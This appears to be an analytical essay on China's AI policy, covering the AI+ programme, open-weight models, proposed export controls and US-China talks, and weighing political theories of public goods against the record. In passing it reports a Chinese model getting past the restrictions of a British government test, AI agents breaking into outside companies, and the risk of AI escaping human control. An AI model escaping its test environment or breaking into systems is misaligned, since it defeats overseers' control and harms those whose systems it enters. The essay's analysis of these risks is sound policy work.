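In August 2025 the State Council launched "AI+", a programme to spread AI through the economy and government. It aims for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70% of their potential use by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. The party's proposals for the 2026–2030 five-year plan call for AI+ in all areas and for better AI governance, but only adoption has numerical goals.

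Beijing's treatment of open-weight models is a good indication of its priorities. Once a company publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall them, and users can remove the model's safeguards. The NDRC nevertheless promised in November to keep encouraging open AI during the new plan. Open models help Chinese companies win users abroad, and they also have defensive uses. The Standard reports that Hugging Face used one from the Chinese company Z.ai to investigate the July break-in, after more restricted American models had proved less useful.

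In October 2026 the commerce ministry proposed export controls on AI. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that exporters had to start registering the listed technologies at once, before the controls became final. The controls would cover models trained on sensitive data that have at least 2 trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) or rank among the world's ten best. The ministry said it wanted to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control. But The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that the controls would exempt open-source technology already in the public domain, so a terrorist could still download a published model, while a foreign company would need a licence to buy an unpublished one. Protecting Chinese technology therefore explains the design better than preventing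 misuse does.

### Talks with the United States

American and Chinese leaders agreed in November 2024 that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026 Donald Trump and Xi agreed to hold regular talks on AI, which the Trump administration calls "super intelligence", and to set up a channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. The White House said the talks would take place by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

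In The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two governments to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in command of them. Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's account in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed to involve humans in all major military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement.

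It is unclear whether the promised exchange took place. The leaders discussed AI before the end of November, but neither Bessent nor Xinhua described a meeting of experts or any exchange of testing methods. A conversation between leaders would meet the deadline only if the promise is interpreted loosely.

The talks have not slowed the competition. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that the United States tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips three days before the summit. An incident channel requires little of either government, and neither has agreed to let the other inspect its laboratories.

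### What each explanation predicts

The explanations for China's earlier public goods give different predictions for AI.

| Explanation | Prediction | Record so far |
|---|---|---|
| Small W | Neglect of risks that are spread across the population | Binding rules on political content, but mostly guidance on catastrophic risk |
| Large W in absolute numbers | Heavy investment in safety research | No published budget on that scale |
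| Performance legitimacy | Action after harm that people notice | Binding rules on everyday harms, but early warnings about loss of control |
| Cadre evaluation | Action where officials can measure results, with concealment | Targets for adoption and tests of content, with few public incident reports |
| Revolution constraint | Jobs and unrest first | Strict control of speech that could mobilise people, and promises to protect workers |
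| Composition of the coalition | Policy that depends on who holds office | Too early to tell |

China's small winning coalition explains the difference between binding rules and guidance quite well. A leader who depends on a few thousand people has good reason to control what chatbots say about him, and less reason to pay for tests that protect 1.4 billion. The theory's prediction is less clear for loss of control, because an AI system that escaped human control would also escape the party's control. Sheehan and Singer list this risk among the party's fears.

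The worked example with different preferences shows roughly how much this could matter. Suppose the coalition consists of 5,000 officials and generals, and the price of a unit of AI safety is 1,000,000. They would devote half of the spending to AI safety if each gave it about 14 times as much weight as in the basic example. It would be remarkable for them to value cleaner air that much, but perhaps not protection against losing power or being killed. Even a small coalition could therefore spend heavily on preventing the danger if leaders took it seriously.

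If absolute numbers matter, China should invest heavily in safety research because, like vaccine research, it costs the same however many people it protects. The lack of visible spending counts against this explanation. However, any government has less reason to pay for safety research when its laboratories can use what others publish, as Chinese laboratories can.

Performance legitimacy fits the rules on labelling and chatbots fairly well. In 2023 Chinese newspapers reported that a caller had used AI to imitate a man's friend and tricked him into sending 4.3 million yuan, but China had required labels on some synthetic media a few months earlier. TC260 also described loss of control in 2024, well before AI agents had broken into any outside company. The government can evidently anticipate harm, although anticipating it is much easier than preventing it.

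Cadre evaluation probably matters less for AI laboratories than for factories. A few large companies build the most capable models, and the central government can supervise them directly, as it does nuclear plants. Local officials matter more for adoption, since they can count how many firms and offices use AI, but they have little to gain from checking whether the software is safe.

Some evidence points to concealment. Colville explains in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that Chinese companies must report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities but need not tell the public. Z.ai took down its public list of software flaws found by its model and said future findings would go through state databases. None of the Chinese developers' technical papers that Colville describes reports an agent breaking out of a properly secured test environment. But according to The Standard,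 researchers said that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got past the restrictions of a British government test in August 2026.

This secrecy may have a different cause from the secrecy during the famine and in Wuhan, when officials were protecting their careers. American law does not generally require public disclosure either, and publishing an unfixed software flaw can help attackers. Still, if a Chinese model caused serious damage, outsiders might learn of it late.

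The revolution constraint explains why the 2023 rules are strictest for services that could mobilise people. The government's response to job losses is a better test, because a government that fears unrest should slow AI adoption where it causes layoffs, or compensate the workers. The NDRC has promised to monitor job losses and provide a safety net. SBS's *중, '통제 불능' 우려 확산에 AI 규제 강화* interprets the planned regulation partly as a sign that Beijing is wary of large-scale social disruption. So far, however, the state is promoting adoption in every industry and has not delivered the promised help for workers.

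If the composition of the coalition matters most, policy should change when the officials in charge change. Officials responsible for industry have reason to favour adoption, while those responsible for security may favour control. The state security minister, Chen Yixin, called in September 2026 for much stronger AI security. He was concerned about American models attacking Chinese infrastructure, so if he gained influence, China might improve its cyber defences without further restraining its own developers. The party congress due in 2027 will allow a better test of this prediction.

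### Why AI differs from earlier public goods

Preventing a global AI catastrophe would benefit every country, whereas clean air in Beijing mainly benefits people in and around the city. China has about a sixth of the world's population. Suppose its people would receive a sixth of the benefit and the ruler would collect a third of that, as in the earlier example of encompassing interest. He would then receive an eighteenth of the total and stop spending once the last yuan prevented 18 yuan of harm worldwide. Even a government that cared equally about all its citizens, but not about foreigners, would stop once the last yuan prevented 6 yuan of harm. A democracy of the same size would have this problem too, so low spending on AI safety would not by itself show that a small coalition was the cause.

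Competition with the United States weakens China's incentive to restrain AI development. Suppose American and Chinese models each have a 1% chance of causing a global disaster in a given year. If only China stops, it gives up the benefits of its own models and still faces the 1% risk from American ones. If both countries stop, both risks disappear. A Chinese leader who would accept a joint pause might therefore reject pausing alone. Trump has the same incentive, and said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

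Many precautions do not require pausing AI development. Testing whether a model can help make biological weapons takes a few weeks and costs a small fraction of what training the model does. Better laboratory security would also protect Chinese companies' secrets. Although competition is a good explanation for why China has not stopped building powerful models, it does little to explain why so few developers publish their test results.

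Preventing an AI disaster, like preventing a famine, would bring leaders little public credit. But China learned to prevent famine only after living through one, and the first serious AI accident could be too large for anyone to learn from.

### Commitment, control or diplomacy

Several researchers believe that the Chinese government takes these dangers seriously. Brian Tse, head of Concordia AI, told The Standard that Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks but differ in how they describe and rank them. Hong Yanqing, a law professor in Beijing who wrote an explanation of the 2025 framework, considered its attention to extreme risks one of the most important changes.

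Sheehan and Singer take a middle position. They expect political content to remain the party's main concern and find that the party gives more weight to developing AI than to the risks. But they think the technical detail may be giving substance to what was mostly symbolic talk about safety. They also doubt that the framework is mainly diplomacy, because the 2025 version came out at a domestic event, China's Cybersecurity Week, when the government could have waited a week and presented it at the United Nations. TC260 released version 3.0 at the same event in 2026, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

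The measures can be read as a means of control because reports of incidents and software flaws go to the state, which can use them to protect the public but also to hide failures or attack foreign networks. The evidence that the measures serve diplomacy comes more from how officials use the framework. ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) reports that a foreign ministry spokesman cited version 3.0 the day after its release while arguing for a larger United Nations role in governing AI.

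These motives can coexist. A rule that requires a person to approve an AI agent's risky actions makes the agent safer, gives the state someone to hold responsible and can serve as a model for other countries. The text of a policy is therefore poor evidence of why the government adopted it, and what the government gives up to enforce it is better evidence.

### Evidence to watch for

Mandatory tests for dangerous capabilities would be the clearest sign of a serious effort. They would have to cover biological weapons, cyberattacks and escape from human control, apply to models that companies use only internally, and let a regulator stop a release. If China adopted such tests before any disaster at home, neither performance legitimacy nor selectorate theory, which predicts neglect when W is small, would explain it well. If China adopted them only after a Chinese model had caused visible damage,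 that would support the performance legitimacy explanation.

The promised rules on incident disclosure will test the prediction that incidents will be concealed. If companies have to report incidents only to the authorities, little will have changed. Prompt public reports of embarrassing failures, including those at state-owned companies, would be strong evidence against the prediction.

A delayed release would be informative if the government held back a valuable model over the danger of its capabilities rather than the political content it might produce. The chatbot delays of 2023 do not meet this standard. If China held back models only when American companies did the same, competition would be the better explanation for its earlier lack of restraint. If it held them back alone, it would be giving up revenue and influence to protect people everywhere, including billions who live under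 other governments.

Open-weight models offer another test, because Beijing would have to choose between safety and a strategy that has helped its companies. Those companies would lose foreign users if Beijing banned them from publishing the weights of models that fail a safety test for biological weapons risk. The export controls proposed in October would not have this effect, because they make open models easier to export than closed ones.

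Beijing's response to layoffs caused by AI would test the revolution constraint. If the constraint drives policy, the government will restrict AI first in occupations whose workers can organise, such as taxi and delivery drivers, and will do less for office workers who lose their jobs one at a time. Equal help for both groups would suggest a motive other than preventing revolt.
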